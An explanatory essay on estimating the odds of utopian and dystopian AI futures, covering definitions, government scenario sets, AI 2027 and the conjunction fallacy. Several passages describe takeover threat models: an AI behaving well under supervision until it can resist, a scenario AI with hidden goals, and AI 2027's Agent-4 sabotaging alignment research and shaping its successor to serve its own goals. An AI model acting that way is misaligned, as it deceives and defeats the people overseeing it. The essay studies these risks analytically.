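# Utopian and dystopian AI futures: estimating their odds and describing abundance credibly

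## What counts as a utopian or a dystopian AI future

In a utopian AI future, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made life very good. In a dystopian one, it has made life very bad or ended it. People have discussed how thinking machines would affect society since the field of AI began. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the focus is often on the dangers, though some recent works describe an AI utopia in detail. In *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*, the economist Kaushik Basu describes a debate that swings between the extremes of an unprecedented rise in living standards and a sharp fall in demand for human labour that brings unemployment and conflict. Both could happen at once, which is one reason the two labels describe possible futures so poorly.

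Some of the disagreement is about questions of fact, such as how capable machines will become and how soon, but a surprising amount is about how people define their terms.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work. For example, a single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software about as well as its employees do. Definitions vary widely. Basu defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. He notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

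The quarrel became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a researchers' association, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists, and scores on a single benchmark can vary with the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. According to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, keeps to the stricter standard of the full range of human cognitive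 ability.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that is more capable than large organisations of humans, so it would have to outdo a drug company's whole research division, not only its best chemist.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. If a hospital tells a misaligned system to shorten its waiting list, for example, the system might strike patients off the list instead of finding more appointments. The blogger Fernando Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, distinguishes intent alignment, where an AI reliably does what its operator wants, from value alignment, where it follows some impersonal system of values. An AI with perfect intent alignment would still be a disaster for everybody else if its operator were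 a tyrant.

People could lose control in two broad ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, for example by behaving well under supervision until they are strong enough to resist it. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI takes over their work, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and about 70% of spending comes from consumers. If AI does the work, that dependence ends. In one of the paper's examples, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as their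 shared premise.

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists autocracy after AGI among the events that could force civilisation onto a single trajectory. Such an autocracy could be hard to reverse because a dictator with AI soldiers and AI police would not have to fear a mutiny.

Abundance is a state in which most goods and services take very little labour or income to obtain. Genewein and colleagues give an example for cognitive work. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight, and just under $1,000 after ten. This is an extrapolation, and it covers only tasks that AI can already do. The example also leaves out positional goods, such as the best house on the bay, which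 stay scarce however rich everyone becomes because their value depends on others having less of them.

### From "no place" to viatopia

Thomas More published *Utopia* in 1516. He first called it *Nusquama*, from the Latin for "no place", as Thomas More Studies' *Commentary 2023 UTOPIA* (2023) shows from a letter he wrote to Erasmus that October. The Greek name he settled on also means "no place" (*ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place") but sounds like *eu-topos*, "good place", and he meant readers to hear both. In a short poem at the front of the early editions, reprinted in The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*, the island boasts that it has outdone Plato's ideal city and deserves the name "Eutopie". Nobody knows who wrote the poem, but it may well have been More.

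Someone who calls a proposal utopian may still mean that it is excellent, impossible, or both. The term "eutopia" is useful because it keeps only the positive meaning and describes a future that is very good by an attainable standard rather than perfect.

A second difficulty is that a society imagined as a utopia can look dystopian to later readers. The people of More's island work six hours a day, hold property in common and have free hospitals, but they also keep slaves, and they enslave any citizen caught twice travelling without a passport. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that scores of supposed utopias since Plato look dystopian to modern readers, and that whatever anyone designs today will probably look just as bad to their descendants.

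One response is to aim for steady improvement rather than a final state. In *Protopia*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026), who coined that word in 2011, recommends a future that is only one or two percent better each year. The improvement is barely noticeable at the time, but it compounds. A quantity that grows 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one that grows 2% doubles in about 35. It is harder to say what should be measured, since health, rights and incomes share no unit. Kelly thinks utopia is impossible, because new problems drive progress, and undesirable, since "one person’s utopia will become another person’s prison." He expects AI to create the greatest problems yet and considers that compatible with progress.

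Forethought's essay objects that solving the most urgent problem first gives no guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. It doesn't tell anyone whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to be safer. The essay therefore proposes viatopia, an intermediate state from which many good futures remain reachable, without choosing among them yet. Others would rather rehabilitate the word "utopia". In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) calls for a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope, arguing that averting an apocalypse is not enough to aim for.

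### Forecasts, scenarios, visions and plans

Writing about the future of AI comes in several kinds, and readers often judge one kind by the standards of another.

A forecast states how likely something is so that it can later be scored, while a vision describes a future that its author wants others to aim for. Hassabis has offered both. The newsletter piece *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes him as expecting AGI "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", followed by a world of radical abundance with asteroid mining, nuclear fusion and hydrogen fuel from seawater. His date could prove right even if that world never arrives. The date is also harder to score than it looks, because people define AGI differently. By Huang's standard, AGI came in 2026, before the range Hassabis gave, but by Hassabis's own standard the forecast could still come true.

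A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could unfold, with or without a probability. Kulveit and colleagues describe one they call "relative disempowerment". Labour's share of income drifts towards zero, but people live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income. Output grows fast and economic statistics look good, but AI systems control more and more of the economy's resources, until almost all activity serves their operations and hardly any of it meets human wants. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possibility, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

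A plan is a recommended sequence of actions meant to reach a stated outcome. "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a sequel to the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The sequel also contains a scenario. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter sympathetic to fast technological progress, objects to the scenario's economics, in which growth is 50% in 2032 and averages 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter suggests that a single absurd premise may discredit the whole work. That seems too broad. If the growth figures are absurd, they undermine the scenario and any step of the plan that relies on them, but whether the two governments could or should agree to a delay are separate questions.

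Forecasts, scenarios, visions and plans fail for different reasons. Events can refute a forecast. A scenario fails if its steps don't fit together, but it may still be good if it never comes true. A vision fails if people would hate living in it, and a plan fails if nobody can carry it out or if it would lead somewhere other than its goal.

### Four things to settle first

A forecaster can answer "Will AI bring utopia or dystopia?" with a percentage only after somebody settles four things.

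Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare when they cover different periods. Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10–20% "within a few decades". Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* says that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds above 10% "within the decade". It is unclear from the published figures whether the two men disagree. If "within the decade" means the next ten years, and the risk is the same every year, then 10% in ten years becomes 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, in thirty, which is well above the top of Hinton's range. If instead nearly all the danger falls in a few years around the arrival of superintelligence, the longer period adds little and they may roughly agree.

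Whether a future is utopian or dystopian also depends on whose lives count. An estimate might cover people alive today, everyone who will ever live, or only the citizens of rich countries, and it might also include AIs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the philosopher Will MacAskill said he had no clue what a good society looks like when humans share it with trillions of AI beings. If those beings have no experiences, their number is irrelevant. But if their experiences matter as much as human ones, people make up less than 1% of the population that counts, and a future that is wonderful for humans and miserable for AIs is a dystopia.

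The threshold for "very good" or "very bad" matters even more. Relative disempowerment, for example, is hard to classify. It counts as very good by living standards, but Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. People seem to agree more readily about which futures are very bad than about which are very good. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that nearly every value system condemns extinction and mass suffering, but that flourishing is contested. Some philosophers compare outcomes with the best future physically possible, and by that measure even a very pleasant world may count as a failure.

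The last item is whether the estimate is conditional on AGI arriving. "A 40% chance of utopia if we get AGI" and "a 40% chance of utopia" are different claims. If someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the chosen date and thinks utopia is impossible without it, their conditional 40% becomes an unconditional 20%. Because the term AGI is loose, people can also disagree about whether the condition has already been met. For anyone who accepts Huang's announcement, it has, and the two numbers are the same.

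### A scale of outcomes

Two labels are too few for the possibilities above. Five are enough for most purposes.

| Outcome | Meaning | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans survive | A misaligned superintelligence takes the resources that people need to live |
| Bad lock-in | People survive in a bad state that is very hard to reverse | A permanent autocracy that AI systems enforce |
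| Mixed | Large gains and large losses together | Cheap goods for nearly everyone, but little paid work and little political influence |
| Ordinary | Change on the scale of earlier technologies | AI helps workers more than it replaces them; jobs shift and most people are fine |
| Eutopia | Very good by an attainable standard | Widely shared abundance, with people still in charge of their own lives |

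The ordinary row deserves more attention than it tends to get. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI may be a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its effects would then be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Kelly, who thinks the present world is already a protopia, would be content with that outcome.

The order of the categories is approximate. Many people would prefer a mixed future with a cure for cancer to an ordinary one without it, and some would rate the worst lock-ins below extinction. The boundaries are approximate too. In the future Borretti calls the "permanent underclass", AI short of superintelligence automates almost all jobs, and everyone lives on capital or welfare. This future could count as mixed, because material goods may be plentiful, or as bad lock-in, because a person's place in society permanently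 depends on how much capital they held when the change came.

Now take an invented person, Ana, who is thinking about the year 2100 and counts only human lives. She gives extinction 5%, bad lock-in 15%, a mixed future 30%, an ordinary one 35% and eutopia 15%. Three people ask for her chance of utopia:

- The first means eutopia as the table defines it. Ana answers 15%.
- The second means a world in which most people are materially far better off than now. Ana expects that of her mixed futures as well, so she answers 45%.
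- The third follows Kelly and means any world that is somewhat better than today's and still improving. She thinks her ordinary futures qualify too, and answers 80%.

Her chance of dystopia also depends on the definition. It is 20% if she counts only extinction and bad lock-in, and 50% if she agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that a rich but powerless humanity has lost something enormous. A journalist could truthfully report that Ana gives utopia 45% and dystopia 50%, even though both figures include the same mixed futures.

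Suppose Ana also puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60%, using a strict definition of AGI, and thinks eutopia is impossible without it. Her probability of eutopia given AGI is then her overall 15% probability of eutopia divided by 60%, which is 25%.

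## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

A government that plans for AI needs to know whether its policies would work in several very different futures. A single storyline such as *AI 2027* can't show that, however careful it is. Institutions therefore tend to build several scenarios and choose them for contrast rather than likelihood.

### Origins

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American military think tank RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Nobody had data on nuclear wars, so he reasoned through invented ones. He took the word "scenario" from the film business. Government agencies in the United States and France also began using the method in the 1950s, for policies that would last decades, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues,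 2014). Crawford credits Gaston Berger with the separate French school, *La Prospective*.

Pierre Wack, of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, made the method famous in business. Shell took up scenarios in the late 1960s, and its managers had already thought about a sudden rise in oil prices when one came in 1973. Shell reportedly climbed from seventh to second among the big oil companies, though Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* notes that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios. Shell's story is weak evidence that they work, because it concerns one company in one crisis, and firms whose scenarios missed the oil shock had little reason to publicise them.

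### The procedure

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It made the first quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) documents the method, which has seven steps:

1. List the drivers, meaning anything that could push the future one way or another. GO-Science listed 27 uncertain ones, from shortages of computing power to public sentiment.
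2. Pick the critical uncertainties: factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is highly uncertain. GO-Science grouped its 27 drivers into five, which were capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Important but fairly predictable trends, such as continued improvement over the next few years, went into the background of every scenario.
3. Set two extremes for each uncertainty that are still plausible by the target date. For access, big technology companies control the models at one extreme, and start-ups and open-source developers flourish at the other.
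4. Combine the extremes in every possible way. Five uncertainties with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
5. Discard the combinations that make no sense. GO-Science got down to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.
6. Write a narrative for each survivor. This puts back the detail that the two-ended scales left out, including scores between the extremes. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, has 4 out of 5 for capability and 3 for use.
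7. Test policies against every scenario.

The combining and discarding come from general morphological analysis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) explains that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered the technique for problems with many dimensions that nobody can quantify, and that later researchers computerised it. The user lists every form the thing being studied could take, then removes the impossible ones.

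This method is practical because people judge pairs of conditions instead of whole futures. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 judgments to make. Suppose the experts decide that very capable AI and very low use can't go together. That rules out 8 of the 32 possible futures, because each of the other three uncertainties could go either way. Ruling out a combination of extremes for two of those other three uncertainties leaves 18. Judging pairs saves more work when there are more uncertainties and more levels for each. Six uncertainties on five-point scales produce 5⁶ = 15,625 possible futures but only 375 pairs of conditions to judge.

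Ritchey (2022), in an overview also called *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three reasons to veto a pair of conditions. The two may contradict each other logically, they may be highly improbable together based on experience, or the users may reject the pair on normative grounds, which they should do openly and carefully. He reports that vetoes can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations, while GO-Science removed 59% before its vote.

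### The five scenarios of 2026

GO-Science published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026 because AI and world politics had both changed so much. It keeps the method and most of the themes but has six critical uncertainties instead of five. The effect of AI on jobs, which used to be part of "use", now has its own scale because a country could use AI everywhere and still employ nearly everyone.

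Each scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers the range GO-Science considered plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in mid-2026. But the description of that score is already out of date. It describes AI that supports discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself, and AI systems had settled major open problems in mathematics before the end of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
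|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough, and GO-Science's own charts differ from them by a point in places.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI adds little to growth and job losses stay within a few occupations. This scenario is the closest in the set to an ordinary outcome, since AI's economic legacy might resemble that of office computing in the 1990s if the obstacles persist. In Open Frontier, AI is equally limited, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. This gives businesses cheap AI but also lets criminals launch constant cyberattacks.

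AI is also equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so wages rise and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff with AI, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go to two American companies.

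In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks. It acquired hidden goals during training, and it runs critical systems because governments in an arms race dismissed the warnings.

The two matched pairs are the best feature of the design. The scenarios in each pair assume equally capable AI but have different outcomes, so readers can see that they can't predict how good the future will be from AI's capability alone.

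### Testing a policy

Suppose a minister proposes a scheme to retrain laid-off office workers for other office jobs. In Slow Burn, few people need retraining, so the scheme can easily meet demand. In Open Frontier, most displaced workers find new jobs, but often at much lower pay, so retraining could help. The scheme works best in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs involve overseeing AI.

The scheme fails in Transformation Economy. It trains people for work that firms are automating, while the new jobs mostly need manual skill or personal contact. Falling income-tax revenue also reduces its budget. Take-Off has the same mismatch between training and jobs. The minister could respond by adding courses in care work and construction, which would cost little if few people needed them. GO-Science calls this exercise stress-testing. It aims to find robust policies, meaning ones that do tolerably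 well across all the scenarios.

Planners can also add a shock to each scenario. GO-Science suggests three kinds: the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work, the end of a trend that everyone expected to continue, or an event that nobody expected, such as worldwide agreement on safety standards.

Departments can adapt the set, but leaving scenarios out may limit what they learn. The UK's health department assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier. That choice is reasonable for studying how advanced AI could strain hospitals, but the department can't use those three scenarios to test whether it would regret large investments if AI disappointed.

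Some analysts start from the policy instead. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues studied one such method, "scenario discovery", in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015). It uses statistical algorithms to find clusters of simulated futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals, and each cluster becomes a scenario. This finds weaknesses that a workshop might overlook, but it requires a model good enough to simulate the policy, and nobody has one for society after AGI.

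### What GO-Science leaves out

GO-Science gives no probabilities. It argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities won't resolve this. The argument has some merit, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide which dangers to spend money on, so it has to weigh the scenarios somehow. It can make those weights explicit. *AI Alternative Futures*, a project on AI risk, combines morphological analysis with a survey on how likely and serious the various conditions would be.

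Counting scenarios can't give the odds of utopia or dystopia. GO-Science excluded largely favourable futures from its five 2023 scenarios to give officials problems to solve. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth for balance. This raised the share of broadly good scenarios from none to one in five, but nobody claimed that a good future had become more likely. The scenarios also overlap. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five, so their separate probabilities needn't add up to 100%.

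The scenarios also deliberately omit any new policy by the UK government. This makes sense for stress-testing, since a scenario that already contained the government's response would be useless for choosing one. But GO-Science considers it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so any probability given to Transformation Economy would have to be conditional on British inaction. This condition hardly matters for estimates of AI capability, because Britain has little influence over how fast American and Chinese models improve, but it matters much more for estimates of British unemployment.

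A forecaster can still use part of the set. GO-Science groups the scenarios into three levels of AI capability for 2030: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These levels don't overlap if there is an agreed test and a rule for cases in between. A forecaster could give each level a probability and then estimate the chance of a good outcome within it.

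### Five scenarios with two endings each

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts futures by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop advanced AI. Its five main scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

Nine yes-or-no questions underlie the two headline variables, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether a binding international treaty exists. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidates and set aside those that seemed to be mainly causes or consequences of the others. It dropped job loss because it judged that this depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. GO-Science instead gave jobs their own scale, which seems better for anyone who cares about living standards, because the same AI capability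 leads to stable employment in one of its scenarios and mass unemployment in another.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre discarded some of these combinations and published several of its reasons, so outsiders can check them. For instance, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because governments would have too little to gain from racing.

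A second veto is harder to justify. The Centre assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer can't be a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China is less than a year. That follows if the developer is American. But if the developer is Chinese, America has no lead, so both conditions hold. The veto therefore excludes, apparently by accident, futures in which China is far ahead.

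The Centre also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is a fair choice for policymakers, but the set may be gloomier than what the Centre expects.

The endings are the most useful part. In Plateau, technical success leads to the worse ending. Progress has nearly stalled when a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but people have time to adapt and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a rival soon gives away a comparable model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks follows.

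Narratives with dates also become outdated. The Centre finished its work in April 2025, and its Plateau scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026. Progress did not level off. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A later plateau is still possible, so the scenario's reasoning may hold even though its dates were wrong.

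Like GO-Science, the Centre decided not to give likelihoods. Yet one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which people who expect an ordinary outcome would dispute.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Most of the literature explains how to make scenarios and takes their value for granted. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, find that this literature rarely offers robust evidence. A review, *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, describes the research as "Populist Science", practically relevant but low in rigour.

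Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on scenarios and found three, all with students. In one, business students gave wider ranges around their estimates after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident than a control group in their five-decade forecasts of things like world population. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Participants in that experiment also rated their own decisions as better, but self-ratings are a poor test of decision quality.

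Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments with people who plan or use American freight transport. The participants first judged a list of possible investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, ports and railways. They read one scenario, spent a morning discussing it and voted on which investments would suit it. In the afternoon they heard about the other scenarios and judged the list again.

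In the experiment at a port, average confidence was 81.1% before participants worked with scenarios and 81.4% after, even though 198 of the 285 judgments had changed. The direction of change depended on the scenario. After working with only one scenario, participants changed 62 of their individual judgments on investments that suited it, and 63% of those changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. This should worry anyone who reads a single AI scenario. Participants were assigned their scenarios at random, so which one they got had no bearing on what would happen, but it still shifted their judgment.

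The most encouraging result came from a federal agency, where participants chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for a considerably more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. But none of the three experiments had a control group, so a day's discussion with well-informed colleagues might have produced the same shift without any scenarios. The flexibility result also comes from 351 answers by only 27 people, and the statistical test treated those answers as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

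Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran a better comparison in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because it paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely the worst cases are. Guarding against one is wise if it has a 10% chance and probably wasteful if it has a one-in-a-million chance, and scenarios without probabilities don't distinguish the two.

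Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) announced in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they had run three controlled experiments, with results to follow. For now, there is some reason to think that sets of scenarios make people prefer flexible and robust plans, but none of these experiments showed that the plans later turned out better, and none involved AI.

### Common faults

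The crudest sets of scenarios vary only from good to bad. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* describes the usual presentation of a best, a middle and a worst case. For AI, this might mean one future where everything goes well and another where everything goes badly. Such a set obscures mixed outcomes and doesn't show what causes what.

Even careful authors can bundle variables by accident. The 2023 British set had two scenarios with the top score for capability, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4. GO-Science merged them in 2026 into Take-Off, which scores 1 for security. The new set therefore has no future in which superhuman AI is under reliable control, the combination that most hopes for an AI utopia depend on. Someone who knew only these scenarios might take this omission as evidence that superintelligence means disaster.

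Another fault is a comfortable middle scenario. Readers who see three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast and take the others less seriously. GO-Science reduces this risk by placing two very different scenarios at the middle level of capability. Still, Augmented Growth is third of five, has moderate AI and is the most pleasant for Britain, so an official could easily adopt it as the plan. Planners can counter this by using an even number of scenarios, or by making people defend a policy in the scenario they like least.

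The last common fault is a set of scenarios without surprises. Imperial Tech Foresight's *Decisions, decisions* warns that scenarios that are too similar explore familiar risks instead of real uncertainty. Consistency checks can make this worse, because experts reject whatever seems implausible to them, and surprises seem implausible beforehand. The British authors admit that they generally assume more capable AI will also be more widely used, although law or public distrust could prevent it. As a result, none of their five scenarios has highly capable AI that people mostly refuse to use.

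The British scenarios are also cautious about economic growth. In Augmented Growth, the British economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, compared with 100% a year in *AI 2040*. One or both figures may be badly wrong, but a government that tests its budget only against the British scenarios won't learn how the budget would hold up if growth were several times faster than anything in living memory.

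## Writing a single detailed scenario, and why detail misleads

Instead of a contrasting set of scenarios, forecasters can write one dated story. They start from the present, write down what they think will most plausibly happen next, and repeat the process from there. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, takes this approach. It aims to predict correctly, whereas GO-Science chose its scenarios for contrast.

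### The making of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the project, a small nonprofit, had already tried the method in August 2021, when he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he wrote in an introduction reposted by a forum user, Manuel. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted AI models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that a reader who missed the date could mistake the story for a somewhat garbled history of the period.

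That is impressive, but Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo himself says the earlier story got many things wrong. People also remember the earlier story partly because it did well, while failed stories from 2021 get less attention, so this one success is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and did it again. More than 100 people gave feedback, and Alexander rewrote the text in livelier prose.

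Most of the numbers up to the end of 2026 come from trend lines. After that, the dates depend on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. For each milestone, the authors estimate how long human researchers would need alone, then adjust for AI's help. If people would need five years and AI makes the work ten times faster, the milestone takes six months.

The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about the arrival of AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, eight to fourteen people play for four hours, starting in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The authors think that after this point their story is no longer close to a robust prediction. From this same start, the AI followed human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few games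 escalated to a world war. This range of outcomes is a reason not to treat the published ending as the forecast.

In the published story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses a series of AI agents to speed up its research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals that conflict with the company's. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. In October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

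The story splits here into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They based the slowdown ending on the most likely way they could find for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either ending as a plan, and they made their own proposals later, in work such as *AI 2040*.

### What the authors gain from being concrete

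The authors claim that writing out a full scenario makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Someone writing a story has to describe how a very capable AI would win, while in an abstract argument they could just say it would find some way.

Agent-4's behaviour is a good example. In older takeover stories, the AI often escapes from its data centre. AI 2027 questions why Agent-4 would take that risk when OpenBrain already trusts it to help design the next model. It can stay where it is and build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. If that reasoning is right, a company needs to control who designs and checks its next model as well as guard against escape. The story can't establish how likely this is, but it gives safety researchers something specific to investigate.

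A dated story also improves accountability, because people can check its claims later. The authors encourage critics to state their disagreements publicly so that everyone can see who was right.

They also say that writing the story sometimes shows them that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. This claim is doubtful, because imagining something in detail tends to make it feel more likely whether or not it is.

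### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An eleventh step at 80% reduces it to about 9%. Extra detail can never make a story more probable, since every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one.

The words "given that" matter because multiplying separate estimates is correct only if the events are independent, and events in AI stories rarely are. Suppose someone rates ten events separately at 80% each. That could be because there is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast, and each event has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 35% chance if it is slow. The chance of all ten is then about 45%, because they tend to happen together. It could be as high as 80% if they always happen together, or as low as zero if they make each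 other less likely.

Picking the most likely next step each time doesn't guarantee the most likely story. If governments have a 40% chance of signing a treaty on AI, an author using this method writes "no treaty", which has a 60% chance. But if six equally likely futures could follow without a treaty and only one could follow with it, each of the six has a 10% chance, while the future with the treaty has a 40% chance.

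People could lose control of AI in many ways, so the chance that it happens may be far higher than the chance of any one story about how it happens. A critic who shows that China is unlikely to steal Agent-2 in February 2027 considerably weakens the scenario that includes this theft, but barely weakens the case for worrying about AI takeover.

Hopeful stories can also seem more likely than they are. A plan that needs ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, fails 89% of the time. The risk of failure is easy to underrate because it is spread across many different mishaps, each fairly unlikely.

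### The conjunction fallacy

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high for an event that can't be more likely. (The averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers can't dominate.)

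The same thing happened with a question about oil. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but they gave the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance. In Canada, 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to such a flood after an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In Istanbul, though, each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible cause that hadn't occurred to the others. If so, the mistake was the others' failure to think of that cause, and a scenario would have helped them.

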